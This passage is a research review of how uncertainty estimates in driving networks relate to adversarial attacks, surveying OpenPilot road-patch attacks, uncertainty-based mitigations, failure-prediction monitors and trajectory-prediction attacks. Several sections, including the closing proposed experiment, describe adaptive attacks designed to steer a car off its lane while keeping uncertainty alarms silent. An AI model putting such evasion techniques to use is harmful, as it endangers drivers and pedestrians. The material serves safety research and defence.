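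The version that Loquercio and colleagues published in 2020 contains no test against an adversarial attack. The data variance would in any case be a doubtful warning signal, because it describes random noise, whose effects mostly cancel out across the image. For example, a linear steering network might take an image of 10,000 grey pixels, with a change of one grey level in any pixel moving the angle by 0.001°. Random noise with a variance of 2, the value assumed for the Udacity camera, would typically move the angle by 0.14°. An attack that changed every pixel by 1.4 grey levels, about the standard deviation of that noise, could move it by 14°. The data variance would stay the same, because in a linear network it depends only on the weights and the assumed noise. In a deep network it also depends on the image, but it does not necessarily rise when the image is attacked.

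Even random noise made the estimates less accurate when it was stronger than assumed. In a separate steering test, Loquercio and colleagues kept the assumed noise variance at 0.01 but raised the actual variance to 0.1. Their method's log-likelihood, for which higher is better, fell from 0.95 to 0.11. The other methods also got worse, and the log-likelihood of the one with learned variance fell from 0.99 to −0.11.

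Nothing in the steering test responded to the uncertainty, but a controller did in a further experiment with a simulated drone. A network corrected the drone's flight model, and the controller ignored the correction whenever the uncertainty exceeded five times its usual average. This reduced the tracking error by about 2% on a circular course and 8% on a figure of eight, compared with always applying the correction. The drone flew manoeuvres absent from the training data, but it was not attacked.

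### A patch that lowers confidence in the lane lines

OpenPilot is open-source driver-assistance software that can keep a car in the centre of its lane. Its network takes camera images and outputs the left and right lane lines, a confidence for each line, and a predicted path. A planner combines the lines and the path into a desired path, and a controller computes the steering angle.

In *WIP*, a work-in-progress paper from February 2021, Liang, Jiao and colleagues traced an attack through these stages in a driving simulator. They used a grey patch from earlier research that looks like dirt on the road but makes the car drift. The patch began 40 metres along the road. Confidence in both lane lines fell sharply when the car was at around 30 metres, before it reached the patch or began to drift. At 20 metres per second, the speed in the later tests, this would give about half a second of warning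 before the patch.

OpenPilot already responded to the low confidence, but its response made the attack more effective. When confidence in the lane lines is low, the planner gives them less weight and relies more on the predicted path. Under attack, that path bent to the left. For example, if the midpoint between the detected lines is 0.2 metres left of the true centre and the predicted path is 1 metre left, the car aims 0.28 metres left when the lines have 90% of the weight, and 0.84 metres left when they have 20%.

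At worst, the car drifted more than a metre, and it returned to its lane after passing the patch. It left the lane when the attacker could alter 30% or 50% of the patch's pixels. When the attacker could alter only 10%, the car stayed in the lane but drove less steadily.

### A more cautious planner and controller

In *End-to-end Uncertainty-based Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks to Automated Lane Centering*, Jiao, Liang and colleagues (2021) let OpenPilot drive as usual while confidence is above a threshold. Below it, a second network estimates the uncertainty of 192 points on the lane lines. The network learns to output the data variance, and the model variance comes from 20 passes with a dropout rate of 0.2. The system could do this about 20 times per second.

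The planner then moves each line inwards by one standard deviation, calculated from both variances. If the lines are 1.8 metres to either side of the centre and the standard deviation is 0.3 metres, the corridor narrows from 3.6 to 3 metres. Uncertainty grows with distance, so the two boundaries usually meet ahead and enclose a roughly triangular area.

A weighted average of the two boundaries gives a cautious path, with more weight on the boundary that has less uncertainty. The system mixes this path with OpenPilot's own:

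$$\text{desired path} = (1-c)\,\text{cautious path} + c\,\text{OpenPilot's path}$$

where $c$ is the overall confidence. The lower the confidence, the more the car follows the cautious path. (The first condition in the printed pseudo-code has the threshold the wrong way round, but the text is clear.)

The controller normally penalises steering that brings the car close to a lane line, and it now applies this penalty to the narrower corridor. The car brakes hard while confidence is below the threshold. The system also stores the last seven sets of lane lines, covering 0.35 seconds, and the planner uses the set with the highest confidence. This can help during a brief disturbance, but one test used a patch 96 metres long, which a car at 20 metres per second would take 4.8 seconds to cross.

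Jiao and colleagues first tested the system with recorded images of a straight motorway. A simple motion model calculated the car's position, and the software adjusted the images to match. Under attack, the original system drifted more than 1.5 metres, and the new one reduced this by about 66.8%, to roughly half a metre. Both stayed in the centre of the lane when there was no attack.

They then ran closed-loop tests in a simulator, with the patch 40, 80 or 120 metres along the road and 25% to 100% of its pixels open to change. The new system reduced the car's drift by between 55.34% and 90.76%. With it, the car never drifted the roughly 0.735 metres needed to leave a motorway lane, while with the original system the car left its lane in every test.

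The tests show that the changes together help against this patch, but not how much of the gain comes from measuring uncertainty. Braking cannot explain all of the gain, because the speed was fixed in the test with recorded images. But the cautious path may help mainly by relying less on OpenPilot's predicted path. If the left and right lines are equally uncertain, their inward shifts cancel, and the cautious path is the midpoint between the detected lines. In the earlier example, this midpoint was 0.2 metres to the left and OpenPilot's path was 0.84 metres to the left. With a confidence of 0.2, mixing the two paths gives one 0.33 metres to the left, whatever the size of the uncertainty.

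A useful comparison would be a simpler system, without a second network, that follows the midpoint and brakes when confidence falls. The harm from false alarms also needs testing, because worn markings or glare might lower confidence on an ordinary road, and sudden hard braking on a motorway can cause a crash.

A related design adjusts the distance to the car ahead. *Safe Adaptive Cruise Control Under Perception Uncertainty* (2024) estimates this distance from two camera images with an ensemble of three networks and puts conformal prediction sets around the estimate, which the controller takes into account. The study also measured how large the sets had to be to contain the true distance at a given rate when stored test images were attacked with FGSM. Finding that size requires attacked images with known distances, but on the road a large enough size would have to be chosen beforehand.

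### If the attacker also targets the uncertainty

Jiao and colleagues took their patch from earlier work, which had optimised it to push the car as far from its original path as possible, not to keep confidence high or to control the variance from the second network. The new system depends on the fall in confidence, which was a side effect of the patch.

If an attacker kept confidence above the threshold, the system would follow OpenPilot's path, leave the corridor unchanged and not brake. Confidence and path are separate outputs of the network, so bending the path does not in itself require lowering the confidence. However, high confidence would also give the lane lines more weight in OpenPilot's planner, so the attacker would have to displace the lines as well as the path. The effect would also have to last as the car's view of the patch changed.

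An attack with two aims may be less effective at each than an attack with only one. Ledda and colleagues found that attacks aimed only at uncertainty manipulated it more effectively than attacks that also caused wrong classifications. However, their experiments altered digital images and do not show how much harder a patch with both aims would be to design.

An attacker could still lower the variance from the second network even if confidence had already fallen. The corridor would then be almost as wide as the detected lane, so the controller would let the car drive closer to the lines. If the attack had also displaced the lines, the car could follow the displaced lines with little extra caution.

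An under-confidence attack, which raises the uncertainty, could also do harm, for example by making the car brake hard on a clear road. It could also move the car off centre if it raised the uncertainty of one lane line more than the other, because the planner gives more weight to the line with the lower uncertainty. Suppose both lines are correctly detected 1.8 metres to either side, but the standard deviation is 0.3 metres for the left line and 0.9 metres for the right. The planner gives the left line 75% of the weight, which puts the cautious path 0.9 metres left of the centre. With a confidence of 0.2 and OpenPilot's own path in the centre, the desired path is 0.72 metres to the left, close to the limit for leaving the lane. The controller's penalty for approaching a line would counteract some of this. Jiao and colleagues did not test attacks of this kind.

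### Predicting that the car will leave the road

A monitor can also use the steering network's uncertainty to warn of a failure before it happens. Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024), in *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, tested this in a simulator with NVIDIA's DAVE-2 steering network. They trained it on more than 32,000 images of driving in sunny weather. The car drove at about 30 miles per hour, and leaving the track counted as a failure.

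The monitor records the highest variance between dropout passes or ensemble members in each short time window and raises an alarm when it exceeds a threshold. Grewal and colleagues set the threshold from normal driving alone, by fitting a probability distribution to these values and choosing how rarely a normal window should exceed the threshold. They chose one window in a thousand for small ensembles and one in a hundred for dropout. With one-second windows, the monitor would raise a false alarm in normal conditions about every 17 minutes for small ensembles and every 100 seconds for dropout.

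The test set contained 265 failures. Some happened in rain, snow, fog or darkness, which the network had not seen in training, and others in sunny weather with networks that researchers had deliberately trained with faults. Grewal and colleagues compared the results with those of two existing monitors, SelfOracle and ThirdEye. SelfOracle checks how well an autoencoder can rebuild the camera image, and ThirdEye analyses which parts of the image influence the steering.

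Recall is the share of failures that a monitor predicts, and precision is the share of its alarms that are correct. The $F_3$ score combines them but gives recall much more weight:

$$F_3 = \frac{10\cdot\text{precision}\cdot\text{recall}}{9\cdot\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

The table gives averages over the three groups of tests: extreme weather, moderate weather and faulty networks. The first three columns also average over warnings one, two and three seconds before the failure:

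| Monitor | Precision | Recall | $F_3$ | $F_3$ at 1 second | $F_3$ at 3 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 5 | 78% | 94% | 90% | 96% | 80% |
| Ensemble of 50 | 96% | 94% | 94% | 100% | 84% |
| Dropout, 32 passes | 37% | 92% | 76% | 81% | 69% |
| SelfOracle | 60% | 79% | 75% | 89% | 61% |
| ThirdEye | 24% | 88% | 66% | 69% | 62% |

Ensembles gave the best warnings, and just five networks provided most of the benefit. Warnings three seconds ahead were less reliable than those one second ahead. Earlier research with the same simulator found that three seconds of warning was enough to avoid a failure at this speed.

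The $F_3$ score's emphasis on recall makes sense for safety, but it means a method can score well despite many false alarms. In extreme weather, dropout had a recall of 96% and a precision of 22%, so almost four in five of its alarms were false, yet its $F_3$ score was 71%. The ensemble of five had a precision of only 42% in the same tests.

The small ensemble was also the fastest, at 2.5 milliseconds per image, because its members ran in parallel on a desktop processor. Dropout with 32 passes took 13.6 milliseconds, and the ensemble of 50 took 17.7. All three are fast enough for a camera that takes 30 images per second, but DAVE-2 is a small network, and larger ones would take longer.

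*Uncertainty propagation from sensor data to deep learning models* (2025) instead favored dropout over ensembles for driving, because dropout's uncertainty was more closely correlated with safety and dropout required less computation. It also found that sensor noise raised uncertainty and worsened driving performance, and that the two methods differed considerably in which images they marked as highly uncertain. Correlating with safety differs from predicting individual failures, so the two studies do not directly contradict each other. But the better method in one driving test may not be better in another.

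Grewal and colleagues did not test deliberate attacks, so their results do not show whether the monitor would detect one. Unlike snow or sensor noise, an attack can be designed to evade the monitor. Snow may make the steering angles predicted by an ensemble's members diverge, but an attack computed on all the members could shift those angles in the same direction. The car could then leave the road while the variance stayed below the threshold.

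### Needless alarms and confident mistakes

A monitor of this kind relies on high uncertainty being a sign that the car is about to fail. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Uncertainty Quantification-Based Misbehavior Predictors for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a generator for test cases where this is wrong. The driving system is either uncertain but correct, so the monitor should not raise an alarm, or certain but incorrect, so it should. They used these cases to test dropout monitors with three settings in seven simulations.

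The abstract describes the generator as "generic algorithm-based", probably a misprint for "genetic", the kind of search Unal and colleagues used on LiDAR data. It does not specify how the generator changed the inputs or by how much. The results are therefore evidence about deliberately difficult cases, but they cannot be compared with robustness to FGSM or PGD at a stated perturbation budget.

The monitors worked well on the original test cases but much less well on the generated ones. Uncertain but correct cases lowered one monitor's $F_3$ score by 18 points. The score gives precision little weight, so a loss this large from false alarms alone implies a large increase in their number. For example, a monitor with 92% recall and 37% precision has an $F_3$ score of 80%. For the score to drop to 62% with the same recall, precision would have to fall to about 16%, which would raise the number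 of false alarms per correct alarm from 1.7 to about 5.

Frequent false alarms would have much the same effect as an under-confidence attack, while confident mistakes resemble the result of an over-confidence attack. Changing the threshold does not solve the problem of confident mistakes, because if uncertainty before a failure is as low as in normal driving, a threshold low enough to catch the failure would also raise alarms during much of normal driving.

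## Has the relationship been studied systematically for driving?

As of early December 2026, no known driving study compares several uncertainty methods under adaptive attacks and follows the effects through to the car's movements. Researchers have studied each of these parts in driving, and a few studies combine two or three.

### What would count as comparable

A comparable study would meet five criteria:

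- It uses driving data or a driving simulator.
- It compares several uncertainty methods on the same task.
- It attacks the system deliberately, including with adaptive attacks that take the uncertainty estimate into account.
- It measures how uncertainty relates to vulnerability, for example by checking whether the images with the most uncertain predictions are also the easiest to attack.
- It includes a closed-loop test.

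Research on ordinary images already meets the criteria that aren't specific to driving. Feng and colleagues compared four Bayesian methods under attacks that also lowered the uncertainty. Ngnawé and colleagues measured how uncertainty relates to vulnerability on 10,000 images.

### Attacks without uncertainty estimates

Many closed-loop tests use CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. In *AD²*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) used it to attack Transfuser and Interfuser, two agents that turn sensor data directly into driving commands. The attacker could neither query the agents nor see their weights. One attack blurred the camera images, an effect that sound waves can cause by disturbing a camera's stabiliser. The others added ghost objects or the coloured strips that electromagnetic interference produces.

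The driving score is the percentage of the route that the agent completes, multiplied by a penalty factor for each offence, such as 0.6 for hitting another vehicle. An agent that finishes the route but hits two vehicles scores 36. Transfuser scored 100 without an attack, 0.13 with blur in every image, and 36 with blur in every eleventh image (about twice a second).

These tests also show that staying in the lane is a poor measure of safety. With blur in every fourth image, Transfuser drove an average of 0.13 metres from the lane centre, closer than the 0.23 metres without an attack, but it committed enough offences to lose 82% of its score, leaving it with 18.

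The tests covered a single route of 1,130 metres, so smaller differences may be due to chance. With ghost objects limited to changing each pixel value by at most 4 steps, Transfuser scored 23.4 when they appeared in every image and 1.1 when they appeared in every fourth image. Interfuser scored 100 under some of the interference attacks but 74 without an attack, because it drove so cautiously that it ran out of time.

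Sahu and colleagues also trained a detector that checks whether overlapping cameras and consecutive images agree. It correctly classified every test image as clean or as one of the three attacks, but it had been trained on those same attacks, and the attacker did not know about the detector. They compared it with methods that look only for images unlike the clean ones. These methods detected blur perfectly (an AUROC of 1) but did no better than chance on ghost objects. An uncertainty estimate that responds mainly to unfamiliar images might have the same weakness.

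A University of Waterloo thesis, *Adversarial Robustness of Modular Autonomous Driving Agents for Lane Keeping*, examines a CARLA agent with two networks, one that finds the lane and one that computes the steering angle from the camera image and the detected lane. The thesis applies FGSM and PGD to each network and records how often and how soon the car fails. Attacks on the steering network caused rapid failures, while random noise of the same size hardly affected the steering. Attacks on the lane detector needed much larger changes to have an effect similar to that of the steering attacks. An uncertainty estimate for the lane detector alone might therefore miss the most harmful attacks. Adversarial training of the steering network made the car safer in the closed-loop tests.

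Other recent attacks aim for changes that people can't see. *UniAda* (2026) searches for one faint pattern that works on any image and disturbs both steering and acceleration. On three driving systems, it caused steering errors 2.9° to 8.6° larger than the closest competing attack did. *Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes how barely visible changes can cause abrupt acceleration or wrong steering.

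### Attacks on predicted paths

A car also has to predict where other road users will go. *On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2022) studies an attacker who drives near the target car in a way that misleads its predictions. The attack increased the prediction error by more than 150% across three models and three datasets.

Many path predictors express uncertainty by producing several possible paths, sometimes with a confidence for each. But Hagenus, Mathiesen and colleagues (2024), in *A survey on robustness in trajectory prediction for autonomous vehicles*, found that most of the 17 robustness papers they reviewed used simple distance measures, usually the average distance between the predicted and true paths and the distance between their end points. They object that a large distance doesn't necessarily mean a collision,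 and that these measures ignore the distribution of predicted paths. If an attack made all of a model's predicted paths agree on the same mistake, these distances would measure the size of the mistake without showing that the model was falsely certain.

Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues (2025) restricted the attacker to movements a real vehicle can make. Their attack changes the vehicle's acceleration and path curvature, and a simple motion model converts these into positions. They also check that the attacker can still carry out the intended manoeuvre afterwards. Without this check, an attack might make the target car predict that the attacker will not turn left by moving the attacker to where it cannot turn left, which would make the prediction correct. They designed another attack in which the attacker's vehicle is going to hit the target car while the target's model predicts no collision.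 This would amount to an over-confidence attack if all the predicted paths appeared safe, although they did not design it to control the model's uncertainty.

Certified methods guarantee that no small change to the observed positions can make the prediction unsafe. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *TrajRS*, applied randomised smoothing to predictors of pedestrian paths. They add random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to the past positions of everyone in the scene and count how often the prediction stays within a chosen distance of the true path. If $p$ is a lower confidence limit on that share, and $p$ is above one half, the smoothed predictor is safe against any change with a Euclidean length of up to

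$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

where $\Phi$ is again the standard normal distribution function. If $p$ is 0.95 and $\sigma$ is 0.4 metres, $R$ is 0.66 metres.

One version of the guarantee covers only the best of 20 predicted paths, but a car cannot identify that path in advance. A stricter version requires practically all predicted paths to be safe. In one street scene, with an allowed average error of 2 metres, two of the four predictors reached a radius of 0.73 metres, the most that the noise level and sample size permitted. Spread evenly over one pedestrian's eight observed positions, this is about 26 centimetres per position. The method could certify the other two only when the allowed error was at least 3 metres.

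The stricter guarantee can penalise a model for expressing uncertainty. If a pedestrian might cross or wait, a good predictor should include both, but only one will be close to the true path. The calculation also needs the true path, so a car can't run it while driving. In a laboratory, the stricter guarantee took 1,000 noisy copies with 1,000 predictions each, or a million predictions per case.

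*Certified Robust Control under Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) extends guarantees to the controller by combining certified predictions with a control method designed to tolerate errors, and includes a network that estimates road friction. It reports more stable and efficient driving under attack than a baseline without these protections. A guaranteed limit on a prediction resembles an uncertainty interval, but it describes how much an attacker could change the prediction, not how unsure the model is.

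### Uncertainty without attacks

Michelmore, Kwiatkowska and Gal (2018), in *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control*, ran Monte Carlo dropout in a closed-loop simulator, with 128 passes per image. They built two networks based on NVIDIA's DAVE-2. One predicted a steering angle, and the other chose among 200 classes, each 0.25° wide. The classes let them calculate mutual information, which separated unsafe from safe steering choices with an AUROC of 0.77, compared with 0.64 for the variance of the steering angle.

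Mutual information also peaked about one to five seconds before the first five recorded crashes. At the threshold chosen for warnings three seconds ahead, it detected 73% of crashes, with a false alarm rate of 28%. At the simulator's six images per second, that would be about 100 false alarms a minute if the car judged each image separately. Michelmore and colleagues compared three uncertainty measures, but all three were based on dropout, and the study did not test any attacks.

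*Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Wintel, Høeg and colleagues, 2026) generates 128 candidate paths for each moment with a diffusion model, which gradually refines random noise into paths. The spread of these paths shows how uncertain the plan is. A simple safety rule based on the paths improved the driving score by only 1.7%, and this result does not show how an attack would affect the paths.

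Grabowsky, Mütze and colleagues (2025) tested how a driving agent responds to information that its view is unreliable. In *Does Knowledge About Perceptual Uncertainty Help an Agent in Automated Driving?*, they removed vehicles from the agent's view in the CARLA simulator. The agent had to drive 150 metres straight ahead as quickly as possible behind vehicles that braked periodically.

Grabowsky and colleagues trained one agent with an accurate view of traffic, and it always hit the vehicle in front when that vehicle disappeared from its view. Another agent, trained with missing vehicles but given no warning of when they were missing, became cautious even when its view was correct. When they told a further agent exactly which vehicles might be missing, it braked less and followed more closely when its view was reliable. But it finished only a third of the tests in which the errors kept changing,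 even though its uncertainty information was perfect. They removed the vehicles by fixed rules, so the experiment did not include an optimised attack.

### When "adversarial" means fog

A study from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) comes close to combining attacks with uncertainty, but it uses "adversarial" in a broader sense. In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026) tested five object detectors as a simulated car approached a stop sign. They estimated how reliable the detection was from the average and standard deviation of confidence across the detectors. They tested 972 combinations of weather and obstruction, then 1,056 more extreme ones.

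Most of the obstacles were things like parked ambulances, trees and pedestrians. The second set of tests also included graffiti and an adversarial patch from earlier papers, but the study does not describe optimising either against its five detectors, so there is no evidence of a white-box or adaptive attack. The test was not closed-loop, because the car approached at a fixed speed regardless of the detectors' output.

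The study still shows how disagreement between detectors can fail as a warning. In clear weather, Vassilev and colleagues changed the contrast, texture and colour of the stop sign. At about 32 metres from the sign, the detectors' average confidence fell to roughly 0.15, and the standard deviation also fell because the detectors were similarly poor at recognising the sign. In a test with a real car at 25 miles per hour and a person partly in front of the sign, both the average confidence and the standard deviation were close to zero at the stopping distance of 19 metres. Vassilev and colleagues conclude that low disagreement with low confidence indicates a shared failure.

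Their calculation can also exaggerate agreement because it replaces any confidence below 0.20 with zero. Five detectors that each give the sign a confidence of 0.19 therefore appear to agree completely that there is no sign. This could hide a weak but useful signal, especially if an attack weakens the detections without removing them.

*Driving in Corner Case* (2025) uses "adversarial" in another sense, for surrounding vehicles that create difficult traffic situations. Such tests are useful for safety, but they don't measure how the car responds when someone optimises a change to its input.

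### The studies side by side

The table compares the main studies against the criteria. All use driving data, simulation or recorded paths of road users, so they meet the first criterion. "Relation measured" includes any comparison of uncertainty with attacks, failures or difficult conditions.

| Study | Uncertainty methods | Deliberate attack | Relation measured | Closed loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
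| Maag and colleagues | one network pass, several measures | several, not adaptive | attacked and clean images | no |
| Hallyburton and colleagues | dropout | false laser points, not adaptive | attacked and clean data | no |
| Huang and colleagues | learned variance with conformal calibration | PGD, not adaptive | no | no |
| Unal and colleagues | dropout | search for noise that raises uncertainty | no | no |
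| Jiao and colleagues | learned variance combined with dropout | road patch, not adaptive | no | yes |
| Grewal and colleagues | dropout and ensembles | no | uncertainty before failures | yes |
| Sahu and colleagues | none | three kinds, not adaptive | no | yes |
| *Adversarial Robustness of Modular Autonomous Driving Agents for Lane Keeping* | none | FGSM and PGD | no | yes |
| Zhang, Jin and colleagues | several predicted paths | PGD, plus a proof for all small changes | no | no |
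| Michelmore and colleagues | dropout, three measures | no | uncertainty before crashes | yes |
| Wintel and colleagues | 128 candidate paths | no | no | yes |
| Grabowsky and colleagues | perfect information supplied | no, errors follow fixed rules | no | yes |
| Vassilev and colleagues | ensemble of five detectors | none optimised for these detectors | weather and obstructions | no |

None of these studies measures whether an attack succeeds more easily when the prediction was already uncertain, which would be the most direct test of the relation. None tests an attack that moves the car while keeping its uncertainty normal. The proof in *TrajRS* covers attackers who know about the defence, but it bounds errors in the predicted path and does not cover an uncertainty alarm.

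The study by Grewal and colleagues comes closest to a systematic study of the relationship. It compares dropout with ensembles and relates uncertainty to failures in a closed loop, and lacks only adversarial attacks. The misleading test cases of Wu, Hu and colleagues partly fill this gap, but they have no stated perturbation budget.

### How certain the absence is

Several papers describe parts of the gap, but none states that the full combination is missing. In February 2025, Grabowsky and colleagues wrote that using perceptual uncertainty to choose actions was largely unstudied. In November 2025, Ryu, Yu and colleagues called current end-to-end driving systems "fundamentally uncertainty-blind" in *SUPER-AD*. In February 2026, Sahu and colleagues wrote that research on attacks against driving systems still rarely used closed-loop tests. In July 2026, *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* described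 a similar lack of joint analysis for classifiers in general.

Two topic searches of the preprint server arXiv found no study that meets all five criteria, including among papers from 2026. This evidence is limited because such searches can miss journal articles, theses and papers in other languages, and carmakers may have run similar tests without publishing them. The searches can also miss studies that use different terms. For example, Vassilev and colleagues call the disagreement between their detectors "predictive sensitivity". The evidence supports saying that no comparable study is known, but it can't establish that none exists.

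### Possible reasons for the gap

Computing time is a plausible reason for the lack of systematic studies on large driving systems. Suppose an adaptive attack takes 100 steps per image, each step averages 20 dropout passes, and a pass with its gradient takes 30 milliseconds. Each image then takes a minute, and a five-second attack at 20 images per second takes 100 minutes. Researchers can pause the simulator during the computation, as Sahu and colleagues did, but a large comparison would need many such attacks.

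Computing time is a weaker explanation when the steering network is small. The same five-second attack would take about seven minutes at the speed that Grewal and colleagues measured for dropout on DAVE-2, assuming that computing the gradient triples the time per image.

Continuous outputs such as steering angles also make vulnerability harder to define. Dividing the angle into classes lets researchers count any wrong class as an error, but such an error may not affect the driving. Michelmore and colleagues' classification network chose the right class only 67% of the time, yet it drove more smoothly than their regression network and crashed at most about once per lap. Many of its errors were off by only a few classes and did no harm. Researchers therefore need to define a successful attack by what happens to the car.

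Physical limits may also discourage tests of adaptive attacks. Yan and Yin (2025), in *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving*, list 50 attack methods and mark only two as physical. Sahu and colleagues argue that an adaptive version of their sound or interference attacks would need very precise signals, which background noise would disturb. This is a good reason to doubt that such an attack would work on a road, but it doesn't justify leaving the attack out of a simulation. A digital attack with full access shows how badly a defence could fail, and Schumann and colleagues show that researchers can build physical limits into the optimisation.

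Another likely reason is that different researchers study the two subjects and measure success differently. Attack studies usually count errors or crashes, while uncertainty studies look at calibration or warnings before ordinary failures. The different meanings of "adversarial" reflect this separation. The separation may explain the gap for small networks better than cost does, because simulators, attack software and uncertainty methods are all available.

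### The missing experiment

Researchers could start with DAVE-2 and the two-part lane-keeping agent from the Waterloo thesis, then repeat the most informative tests on a larger agent such as Transfuser. They should test an ordinary and an adversarially trained version of each system, because the results of Ngnawé and colleagues apply only to adversarially trained networks. They should compare a learned variance, an evidential network, dropout, an ensemble of five networks and conformal intervals, all built on the same basic network. A network without an uncertainty estimate would serve as the baseline for robustness.

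The attacks should include random noise as a control, PGD aimed only at the steering, and an adaptive version that also avoids the alarm:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\; s\,\mu(x+\delta)\;-\;\lambda\,\max\bigl(0,\;U(x+\delta)-\tau\bigr)$$

Here $\mu$ is the average steering angle over all passes, $U$ is the uncertainty and $\tau$ is the alarm threshold. The sign $s$ is 1 or −1 and sets the direction in which the attack pushes the car. It stays the same throughout the attack so that the steering errors add up. The weight $\lambda$ sets how strongly the attack avoids the alarm, and the researchers should try several values. Separate attacks should raise or lower the uncertainty while leaving the steering almost unchanged. Attacks computed on a different network would show whether apparent robustness comes only from uninformative gradients.

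The main measure of vulnerability would be the smallest budget at which an attack makes the car leave its lane within five seconds. Researchers can reset the simulator to the same starting position and try different budgets. If the search covers 0 to 16 on the usual pixel scale and each trial halves the remaining range, seven trials narrow that range to an eighth of a step. The researchers should repeat some trials, since a larger budget does not always cause more harm in a closed loop.

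The researchers would record the uncertainty at each starting position before the attack and calculate its rank correlation with the smallest attack budget that succeeds there. Bends may make the network more uncertain and also leave the car less room to recover, which could create a correlation even if uncertainty itself had no bearing on vulnerability. The researchers should therefore compare positions with similar road curvature, speed and weather.

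Consecutive images are nearly identical, so the analysis should count starting positions, not images. About 120 positions would give a 90% chance of detecting a rank correlation of 0.3. With DAVE-2 and 32 dropout passes, testing them all would take about four days per attack on one desktop processor. With 200 complete drives per condition, a failure rate of 50% would have a margin of error of about 7 percentage points.

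Every method should have the same false alarm rate on clean roads, for example one per hour. Three hours of clean driving without an alarm would show with 95% confidence that the true rate is at most about one per hour. The researchers should also test a controller that receives uncertainty values from a different drive. It would slow down about as often as the real system but at the wrong moments, so comparing the two would separate the benefit of the uncertainty estimate from the benefit of driving cautiously in general.

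| Question | Result that supports "yes" | Result that supports "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Are uncertain moments easier to attack? | Higher uncertainty goes with a smaller successful budget on similar roads, for most networks. | The correlation is close to zero or changes direction between networks. |
| Does uncertainty reveal an attack? | Alarms come early enough to keep the car in its lane, even under the adaptive attack. | Alarms come only when the attack ignores the uncertainty. |
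| Are uncertainty-aware networks harder to fool? | They need larger budgets than an ordinary network of equal accuracy, including under transferred attacks. | The budgets are similar once the attack targets the average prediction. |
| Can an attacker control the uncertainty estimate? | Small changes cause needless braking or keep the alarm silent while the car leaves its lane. | Either effect needs much larger changes than an ordinary steering attack. |
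| Does responding to uncertainty make the car safer? | The car leaves its lane less often than with uncertainty values from another drive. | The two controllers fail equally often. |
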